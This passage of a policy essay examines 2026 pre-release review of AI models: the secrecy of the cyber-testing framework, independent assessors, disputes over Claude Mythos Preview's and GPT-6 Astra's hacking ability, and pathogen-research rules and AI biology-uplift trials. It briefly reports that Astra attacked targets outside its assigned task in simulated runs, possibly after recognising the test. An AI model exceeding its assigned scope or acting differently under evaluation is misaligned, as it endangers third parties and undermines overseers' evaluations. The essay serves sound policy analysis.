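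Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are reportedly outside the framework. Officials might include them later, according to sources cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The exclusion is hard to defend on grounds of risk, because nobody can recall an open model, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. The practical defence is that a voluntary scheme would never have reached the Chinese companies that make many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that use of Chinese models was a separate fight. This defence doesn't explain the exclusion of American open models, whose developers could cooperate.

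On September 9, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not released it.

### Voluntary rules and licensing

Supporters of the order value its flexibility. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Officials finished the framework in 60 days, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill had not advanced since September 2025. A scheme not set in statute is also easier to revise as models change.

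Critics say the order amounts to licensing in practice, and their best evidence comes from Kessler. In July, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. After what had happened to Fable 5, few companies would dismiss that remark. A company that expects to lose weeks of sales if it refuses will probably cooperate whether or not the law requires it to.

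The comparison has two problems. The threat depends on a legal theory that a court might reject, and a licence would protect its holder better than this scheme does, because the holder could rely on it until the authority gave a reason to revoke it. Anthropic let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch and still lost the model three days afterwards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

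Anthropic's June 12 statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Secrecy may also favour the companies that have seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their conversations. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, so the exclusion may have been only partial. A developer that did not attend cannot tell whether its next model will be covered or how to prepare for the review.

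### Public thresholds and secret tests

According to Mitchell, officials' defenders have cited national security and the framework's evolving nature as reasons for secrecy. National security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a set of realistic hacking tasks could show an adversary which attacks the NSA worries about. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

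Neither point applies to the rules of the scheme. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Knowing who conducts the review, how long it lasts or how to dispute the result teaches a company nothing about attacking a power grid.

Deciding whether to publish the threshold is harder, but export controls offer a precedent for publishing it. The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly by publishing limits on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In 2023 the department set one of the limits at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, so selling it to China requires a licence.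 Anyone can calculate this from a data sheet, while the intelligence about what a foreign army might do with the chips stays secret.

A public limit also encourages companies to design around it. After an earlier version of the rule in 2022, Nvidia sold China a variant of the A100 whose slower connections between chips put it below one of the limits, and the department had to rewrite the rule. An AI developer could train a model to score just under a known threshold without removing most of the danger. This is a reason to keep the tasks secret and change them regularly, but a weaker reason to conceal the level of ability they are meant to detect.

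Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control in the export rules' category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know roughly where the government's concern begins. For cyber capability, officials might publish a description, such as the ability to break into a typical company network without human help in half of all attempts, and keep the test network classified.

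Without something like this, outsiders cannot contest the result. The objectors at Jamestown won because they could name viewpoints that the photo simulations had left out, and nobody can make that sort of criticism of a test they have not seen. Chance also produces errors that a developer would want to challenge. Suppose a benchmark has 50 independent tasks and the threshold is 25 successes. A model with a 45 percent chance of success on each task would fall below the threshold on average, but it would still reach 25 more than a quarter of the time. If the developer knew its score and the threshold, it could ask for a second run. Likewise, a model whose true ability is slightly above the threshold will sometimes score below it and be treated as safe, and the public would then need someone able to object.

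### Independent assessors

Another complaint is that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. This is true of the order if the NSA's director designates models as well as choosing the threshold. The reported framework spreads the review among several officials, but all of them answer to the president. The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a civilian tester would not have. It collects foreign intelligence by breaking into computers, so a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities is useful to it as well as dangerous.

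CAISI is the obvious civilian alternative, since it tests models with companies before release and publishes information about their capabilities. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that a White House directive in June curbed CAISI's work. In July, Kessler still named CAISI as the place where the department assessed risk.

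Another proposal is to have independent assessors do the testing. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside auditors with access to companies' non-public information, and the FRONTIER Act would license such organizations. For a classified threshold, this approach would separate three jobs. The NSA would write the tasks and publicly describe the level of ability it was looking for. An assessor with security-cleared staff would run the tasks on the model, check whether the developer's safeguards held, and record its confidence in the result. A different official would then decide whether the model was covered, and the developer could ask a second assessor to repeat the work.

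The NSA already runs a similar program for commercial security products. Private laboratories test products such as firewalls against published requirements, and an office that the agency manages checks their work. This works for firewalls because the requirements change slowly and a product either meets them or doesn't. Cyber tests for AI models go out of date much faster, and the result depends on how much time and skill the tester puts into getting the model to perform.

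It would be difficult to keep assessors independent. If developers choose and pay their assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient. If the NSA decides who gets a clearance, it can exclude its critics. A panel outside the NSA could choose the assessor for each model and pay it from a common levy on developers. This would address the incentive to be lenient and partly address the NSA's power to exclude critics. Independent assessors would still be scarce, because few people can both design a serious cyberattack and test an AI model, many of those who can already work for the government or the developers, and training more would take years.

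Assessors would also need permission to disagree in public. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic could quote CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards, but no outsider could check whether CAISI had reservations. A short unclassified summary of each assessment would give the conclusion, the main uncertainty and any dissent among the assessors without revealing attack methods. It would also answer the four House members' question about whether every developer faces the same standard.

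## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: disagreement about cyber capability

Officials keep their cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 secret, but two months before the order, experts publicly disagreed about the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model as dangerous, sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and a British government institute ran its own tests. Some sceptics contested the evidence, while others mainly doubted Anthropic's reasons for publishing it. The episode is therefore a good test case for any assessment trigger that depends on expert disagreement. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, adds a further difficulty because OpenAI was at first unsure how capable the model was.

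### Anthropic's claims

According to Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

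Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected comparable models to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix software flaws first. It also said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to refine them on a less capable model.

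Anthropic could describe only the flaws that developers had repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what it found.

### The independent tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* six days later. AISI used two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

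The harder test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts inside the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, so an attempt that stops halfway still provides a measurement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

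AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The difference could be luck, because two equally good versions with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would differ by three or more about 37 percent of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was better.

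The simulations lacked many of the protections a real company has. Nobody was monitoring the network, it had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model its initial access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March using a different measure, the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could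 measure. A regulator could be fairly confident that Mythos Preview had crossed a legal threshold of 8 hours, but could not tell whether it had crossed one of 30 hours.

### Disputes about measurement

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport saw solid incremental progress rather than a frightening leap. On a well-known cyber benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. This is a gain of 16.5 points, but it also means Mythos Preview failed about half as often.

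An incremental gain can matter a lot in a long attack. If a model completes each step with probability p and cannot recover from a failure, it completes all 32 steps with probability p^32. That probability is about 19 percent when p is 0.95 and 52 percent when p is 0.98. This calculation is simplified, since real models can retry a step and some steps are harder than others. Still, Newport could be right about the benchmark even though Mythos Preview did something that no earlier model had done.

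In his May essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, objected that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, even though reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. He argued that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to measure the model if the required success rate were 80 or 95 percent. He added that the tasks cover only software development, that the recent gains may owe more to conventional tools around the model than to the model itself, and that few exponential trends continue for long.

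His point about reliability is a good one for deciding whether a company can leave the model to work unsupervised. It is weaker for misuse, because an attacker who fails can often try again. With a success rate of 3 in 10, ten independent attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Against a defended network the attempts would not be independent, since the first failure might alert someone.

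AISI also had better evidence on reliability in cyber tasks. Its May report describes six self-contained exercises that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computation. Six exercises are a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them, but the result addresses Marcus's objection more directly than METR's graph does. AISI largely agreed with him about trends. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months to 4.7 months, and it warned that the curve was not a prediction.

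*Against credulous AI hype* raises the more basic problem that few benchmark developers do the research needed to show that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The same doubt applies to The Last Ones, because nobody has shown how well its scores predict success against real companies.

### From a test to real harm

Marcus had already argued in April, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, that Anthropic gave the model an easier task than an attacker would face, with a protective feature switched off. He regarded the result as a proof of concept, not an immediate threat, but still thought it showed a need to "get our regulatory and technical house in order".

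People who used such models at work also found that the models needed skilled supervision. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW compared a model to "a brain without a body" and said it works best with a person of matching skill. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks replied that attackers already have the necessary expertise. If both are right, the models help experienced criminals more than beginners, at least at first.

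RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* is less reassuring about beginners, but it supports Marcus on testing. It calls for evaluations with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, while acknowledging that these are much more complex and expensive. AISI had also concluded that such tests were needed and was planning them.

### Comparison with existing tools

The most concrete challenge came from Stanislav Fort, whose company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had featured. All eight found the flaw in one piece of code, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw, one small open model reconstructed the main reasoning, but another labeled the code secure.

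After a reader questioned the result, Fort gave six of the models a repaired version of the first piece of code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model wrongly reported that the code was still vulnerable. Most code is sound, so at this rate false alarms would far outnumber real flaws. If 1 piece of code in 1,000 contained a serious flaw, a model that always found it but raised a false alarm on two-thirds of the rest would produce about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known mistake, but even a 5 percent rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

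Readers in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had pointed the models at the right place, and doubted that the models could turn a flaw into a working attack. Fort had acknowledged the first limit, and also that he sometimes gave hints and did not let the models use tools. He didn't claim that small models could carry out the whole process. He argued that a good surrounding system can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so the system matters more than the model. AISLE's record gives this some support, since outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of the flaws it found with models from various companies.

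Two months later, Anthropic relied on a similar comparison with weaker models in the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak. If Amazon had already narrowed the search, Anthropic's test had the same limitation as Fort's. The logic is sound in both cases, but the weaker models need to be tested on the whole task.

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, compared the model's costs with a human expert's. He estimated that each attempt on The Last Ones cost about $880, so at 3 successes in 10 the model would cost $2,900 to $3,500 per success. An expert could do the job in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625. At AISI's published estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,750, which nearly eliminates the expert's advantage. In May the model became cheaper than the expert, when 6 successes in 10 lowered its cost per success to about $1,470 by the same method. The $880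 was a rough extrapolation, so none of these figures is firm. The comparison also assumes that an attacker could hire an expert, which many cannot easily do.

### Anthropic's motives

Marcus wrote in April that, to a degree, "we were played". Anthropic had reason to advertise a powerful model, and it controlled who could test it. Newport complained that outsiders could hardly judge how much better the model was while Anthropic kept it private. These suspicions were reasonable before AISI published its results, and they are still a reason to discount figures that only Anthropic can check.

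Fort has a commercial interest too, because AISLE would gain if customers believed they didn't need Anthropic's model. As with the tribes' experts at Standing Rock, this doesn't disqualify his evidence, because he published his transcripts and others could check his work.

### Which objections amount to controversy

Under the old American test, a scientific controversy counted only if specific evidence cast serious doubt on a conclusion about an effect. Some objections to Anthropic's claims come much closer to meeting that standard than others.

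| Objection | What it disputes | Scientific controversy? |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark gain is only incremental (Newport) | The measurement | Weak, since both sides accept the scores and differ over their importance |
| A 50 percent success rate is too low a standard (Marcus) | The measurement | Yes, because results at higher rates can answer it |
| The tests were easier than real attacks (Marcus) | The step from test to real harm | Not by itself, because AISI agrees |
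| Small models can do much of the analysis (Fort) | The advantage over existing tools | Yes, with published results that others can check |
| A human expert would be cheaper (Bowley) | The advantage over existing tools | Yes, though it depends on an estimated price |
| Anthropic wanted publicity (Marcus) | The company's motives | No |

The absence of defenders may be the most important gap in the evidence, but AISI and its critics agree that the gap exists. The old regulations treated this kind of uncertainty as a separate factor from disagreement, and a trigger that required experts to contradict each other would not cover it.

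In this dispute the developer warned of a serious effect and its critics thought it was smaller, whereas at Jamestown the company said the effect was small and its critics thought it might be serious. Under California's fair-argument rule, a developer's own substantial evidence of danger would require a full study, even if sceptics had evidence to the contrary. The sceptics' objections would then help the assessors decide how large the danger was. Such a rule would also discourage companies from exaggerating a model's dangers for publicity, since they would then have to submit to an assessment. But a company could avoid the assessment by keeping quiet about what it had found.

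### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI grades its models' cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The highest level in the 2025 version, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. On September 1 it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level for cyber capability, and began a limited release two days later.

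A developer may say it "cannot rule out" a capability because the model did alarmingly well, or because its tests were too easy to show the limits of the model's ability. METR's experience with Mythos Preview shows how tests can turn out to be too easy.

The phrase is more worrying if the tests usually clear models that are below the level. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being Critical before testing, and the tests never clear a Critical model. If they clear 90 percent of models below the level, a failure to clear this one raises the chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or about 53 percent. If they clear only 20 percent, the chance rises to about 12 percent. The developer would use the same phrase in both cases, so it should also publish how good its tests are at ruling the level out.

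"Cannot rule out" closely resembles the first test in *Waddenzee* when it is used as a reason to require an assessment. Under that test, an authority must order a study unless objective information excludes a significant effect. *Pfizer* would also require that the risk not be purely hypothetical, and a model's strong test result would meet that requirement. The phrase is a much weaker reason to refuse release, because tests that a model fails become harder to find as the model improves. Refusing release on that basis would require the stricter European rule that the developer must remove all reasonable doubt.

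The September classification went further, but OpenAI had not necessarily found proof in the intervening 25 days, because a company can also assign a level as a precaution. AISI's simulations of undefended networks could not settle the question either, since the Critical level concerns well-defended targets.

AISI published findings on Astra on September 28. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, reports that with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. AISI thought the model might have done this partly because it recognised the simulation, but could not rule out the same behaviour in real conditions. The result is evidence about what Astra will do without being told to. It also shows some offensive skill, but doesn't establish whether Astra belonged at the Critical level.

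Companies' own scores are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports cyber benchmark scores of 76.3 percent for its own model and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a note, the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

### Which disagreements later results settled

Within weeks, it was clear that Mythos Preview was not unique. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts by April 30, according to Crosley, and four publicly released closed models had completed it by July 23. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published that day, placed Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, well below the most capable models, although it had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

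AISI had cautioned that month that the narrowing gap between open and closed models did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. By the end of September, one open model had nearly done so on at least one measure. Crosley cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

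Fort was therefore right that the capability would not stay exclusive, though Anthropic had predicted this too. Newer and larger models closed the gap, and nobody has shown that the small models he tested in April could have done the whole job. Restricting access gave defenders a head start of a few months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but repairing them takes further work.

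Marcus made one checkable prediction, that Mythos would score below 20 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much paid online work an AI system can do. Anthropic later reported scores of 17.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. He was probably right about Mythos, but a later model exceeded 20 percent before the end of the year. In any case, a model that fails at most paid work can still be dangerous to a computer network.

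The question about defended systems is still open. In July, AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. Crosley recounts that a basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing, while a more advanced monitor noticed some of the activity. That was a single exercise, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations during the companies' own testing showed that AI agents could get into some real systems, but not how often they would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI had published no results from a simulated network with active defenders by early October, six months after Anthropic's announcement.

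## Biological misuse: the rule for pathogen research and the dispute over AI uplift

The environmental laws in the earlier cases focus on a project's own effects and rarely address deliberate misuse. At Jamestown, the Corps of Engineers had to consider how a power line would affect the view, but misuse of the towers was not a concern. Misuse is a concern in research on dangerous pathogens, because a published experiment can help a terrorist as well as a vaccine maker.

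American policy has had a definition of "dual-use research of concern" since 2007, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a government advisory panel, described it. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the term covers research that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products, or technologies" that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. A reviewer can apply this definition without estimating how many people want to start an epidemic, which nobody knows. The word "directly" keeps the category from covering most of biology, since almost any finding about a disease could help an attacker after enough further work.

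### Two papers on bird flu

In late 2011 the board examined two unpublished papers about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each led a team that altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The board could only advise, and that December it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

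The authors then revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board met again in March 2012. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that Fouchier's data would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that the viruses seemed about as dangerous as the original strain. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in the wild. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it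 spread.

This was a scientific controversy, since qualified people gave specific and contradictory accounts of the same evidence. Six of eighteen members would easily have been enough to satisfy California's fair-argument rule, but too few to issue an alert under the voting rule for the EU's scientific panel.

Part of the dispute was about human behaviour, which the ferret experiments could not settle. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier's argument that nobody would use his work for terrorism because there were "terrorist opportunities that are much, much easier". This argument about uplift may well be true of most terrorists, but it is less reassuring about a state programme or a skilled person who specifically wants a pandemic.

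The board also complained that it had become involved too late. It wanted researchers to identify such problems early, not when a paper was ready to print. Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers, including the two team leaders, had agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

### From a list of germs to a forecast

The first government policy, issued in March 2012, required scrutiny of research if it used one of 15 listed agents and reviewers could reasonably anticipate one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent easier to spread. Epstein criticizes the policy for covering a lot of research unrelated to pandemics while holding research that might cause a pandemic to no higher standard than the rest.

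In 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it worked out a better policy. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to compare accurately with the risks.

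The policy that followed in 2017 based special review on a project's expected result instead of its starting material. A project needed this review if reviewers could reasonably anticipate that it would create a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Replacing a training-compute threshold with a capability threshold makes the same change in AI law. Officials above the funding agency could also block the money, so the policy went further than requiring an assessment.

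Some researchers objected that nobody can predict an experiment's result, since otherwise there would be no need to do it. Epstein replies that a policy meant to prevent harm has to rely on a forecast, because it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have been started. An AI developer is in a somewhat better position than a virologist, because it can test a finished model before releasing it.

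Under the 2017 trigger, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. Or most of the relevant research may never have reached the reviewers, much as companies in New York had decided that an AI rule didn't apply to them.

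The wording also failed to settle the most famous dispute about it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 policy covered it. As a precaution, NIH required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the unaltered one. Senator Rand Paul later insisted that the work was "gain-of-function" research, which Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied. Epstein thinks they were using the phrase in different senses, and that NIH was entitled to decide as it did because the policy required so much judgment.

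A 2024 policy broadened the trigger to include pathogens likely to cause moderate disease and removed exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will occur, but an outcome they consider possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

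That definition states whose judgment matters and roughly how likely the outcome has to be, which few of the AI laws do. It is less clear about what happens when experts disagree. If three of ten virologists expect a dangerous result and seven think it highly unlikely, the word "generally" suggests that the majority view prevails.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. The new policy took more than fourteen months. In May and June 2025, NIH issued notices about carrying out the order, including one on ending or suspending projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

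The United States Government (2026) published it on July 20. The rule divides risky experiments into two groups. An experiment gets no federal money if it could have serious consequences for society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, which resemble the effects on the 2012 list. If an experiment "could potentially result" in such an outcome, an independent body must first check that it doesn't belong in the first group. The body should normally finish within 90 days.

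The policy does more than its predecessors to find unreported research. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist who gives a false answer, or misses a dangerous result that should have been reported, can lose federal research money for up to five years.

The wording is a step backwards. The policy reuses the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" but attaches it to the phrase "has the potential", while which research needs review depends on a slightly different phrase, "could potentially result". If the definition applies to that phrase too, experts must see a real likelihood of harm, but otherwise a cautious university might submit almost any experiment on a microbe. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that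 even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague language will cause confusion.

Misclassifying an experiment now also has more serious consequences. Under the earlier policies, reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risk. The 2026 policy forbids funding for the most dangerous group, although, according to a footnote, benefits to medicine "should be weighed" against the harm. Critics quoted in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) warn that losing carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review.

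The ban covers only federally funded work, and according to the policy, stopping private research would require new legislation. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. It creates a group of officials to monitor developments in AI for biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes. The policy therefore does not require a company to get federal clearance before releasing a model that can explain an experiment, even though a university may need clearance to run that experiment.

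### A trial with 153 novices

For years, researchers used tests on paper to assess whether such a model would help a beginner. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes one, the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. Evidence from attack-planning exercises was less alarming. In a RAND study with 45 participants, summarised in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), teams with a language model and the internet did not write significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone.

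Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested AI uplift in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one.

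Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the result is compatible with very different effects. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. From a baseline of 6.6 percent, AI could have cut the success rate to under 2 percent or raised it to 17 percent. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

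They therefore ran a second analysis, which they had not planned, pooling all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent. People with AI also got further before they failed, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69 percent of people succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it.

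The trial provides decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on people like the participants, but only weak evidence about whether there was a moderate effect. Both "no significant difference" and "1.4 times" are therefore poor summaries of the results.

Participants did not use the models especially well, and two in five never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Over the weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

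Newer models could remove some of these limits. A model that makes fewer errors, or asks for a photograph unprompted, might help the same beginners a good deal more. Other limits would remain because of how the trial was designed. It supplied the laboratory and materials, so it could not show how many novices would have obtained them, and it did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

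One of the work's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and hid who had used AI from the people judging the samples. Both precautions leave little room for a funder's preferences to affect the count.

### What forecasters expected

Trials measure how much AI improves people's performance, but regulators want to know how much it raises the chance of an epidemic. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if models acquired certain abilities or if governments and companies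 took certain precautions.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of an event killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Multiplying the increase of 1.2 percentage points by 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

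Most of the experts thought models would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute later had a team of virologists take the test, and the comparison suggested that o3 had already reached that level in April 2025. The experts were wrong by years on a question about capability, which is easier to answer than the question about epidemics.

That doesn't mean the 1.5 percent figure became accurate in April 2025. When the experts imagined models passing the test, they may have pictured AI that was also better at everything else. Hong's trial then showed that models with excellent test scores could be of little help to a beginner in the lab.

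The institute had also asked people to predict the result of that trial. Hong and colleagues report that these forecasters expected 12 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, overestimating both the novices and the models. Generalists predicted better than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most forecasters lowered their estimates of epidemic risk slightly after seeing the result. Their answers also moved much closer together once they knew the result and one another's forecasts.

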